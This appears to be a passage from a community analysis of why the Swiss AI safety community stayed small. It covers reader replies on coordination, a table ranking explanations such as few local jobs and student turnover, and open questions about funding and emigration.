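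One reader replied that Kairos was the closest thing to a central organisation for AI safety, although it had chosen to focus on student groups. Another objected to the suggestion to start the network under the name of an existing national organisation, arguing that a national name would be misleading and might put people off. The second reader also asked how such an organisation could expand without giving up its work at home.

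The author accepted the point about the name but thought starting from nothing would be very hard. A national organisation could begin by holding monthly calls with its neighbours, open them to any group that wanted to join, and later move the work to a separate body with its own name and coordinator.

Poor coordination is a weak explanation for the small size of the Swiss community. Groups across continental Europe have the same problem, yet Estonia has many more effective altruists than expected for its income, and students in France built CeSIA into a national AI safety organisation. The Swiss groups also had contact with other organisations. Safe AI Lausanne hosted a talk by CeSIA's director, and more than 20 organisations came to Zurich in 2025. Better coordination could still help Swiss organisers, who might share course materials or send a promising student to a project in Paris.

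### Ranking the explanations

| Explanation | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few local AI safety jobs | Moderate | Fits the departures from Geneva, the alumni's employers and the pull of London |
| Student turnover | Moderate | Well documented in Geneva, but Oxford and Cambridge have it too |
| High pay in other jobs | Limited | Plausible for engineers, but the Bay Area has high pay and a large community |
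| Dependence on one funder | Limited | Caused delays, but Cambridge and Stanford had the same funder |
| High living and project costs | Limited | Blackpool suggests costs matter, but the fellowship moved to another expensive city |
| Few interested students | Weak | Switzerland ranked high per inhabitant |
| Weak European coordination | Weak | Shared by countries with stronger communities |
| Loss of the fellowship to London | Very weak | The community was already small |

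Low emigration is missing from the table because it depends on the shortage of jobs and because the migration figures count against it.

It is unclear from present evidence whether the community stayed small because there were few AI safety jobs or because other employers paid more. An ETH graduate who joins Google might have preferred an AI safety job in Zurich if there had been one, or might have turned it down over the salary. Organisers would need to attract AI safety employers to the city in the first case and raise salaries at existing ones in the second. If many qualified residents apply for the next few AI safety vacancies in Zurich at ordinary non-profit pay, that would suggest the lack of jobs was the larger obstacle.

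Turnover is just as hard to separate from the shortage of jobs, because both end with a graduate leaving Lausanne. To tell them apart, organisers would have to ask those who leave whether they looked for work in Switzerland first. It is also unclear whether CHERI received less money because it had fewer strong applicants, or had fewer applicants because it could spend less on reaching them. Open Philanthropy has published the purpose of its grants but not its reasons for their size, which would help answer this.
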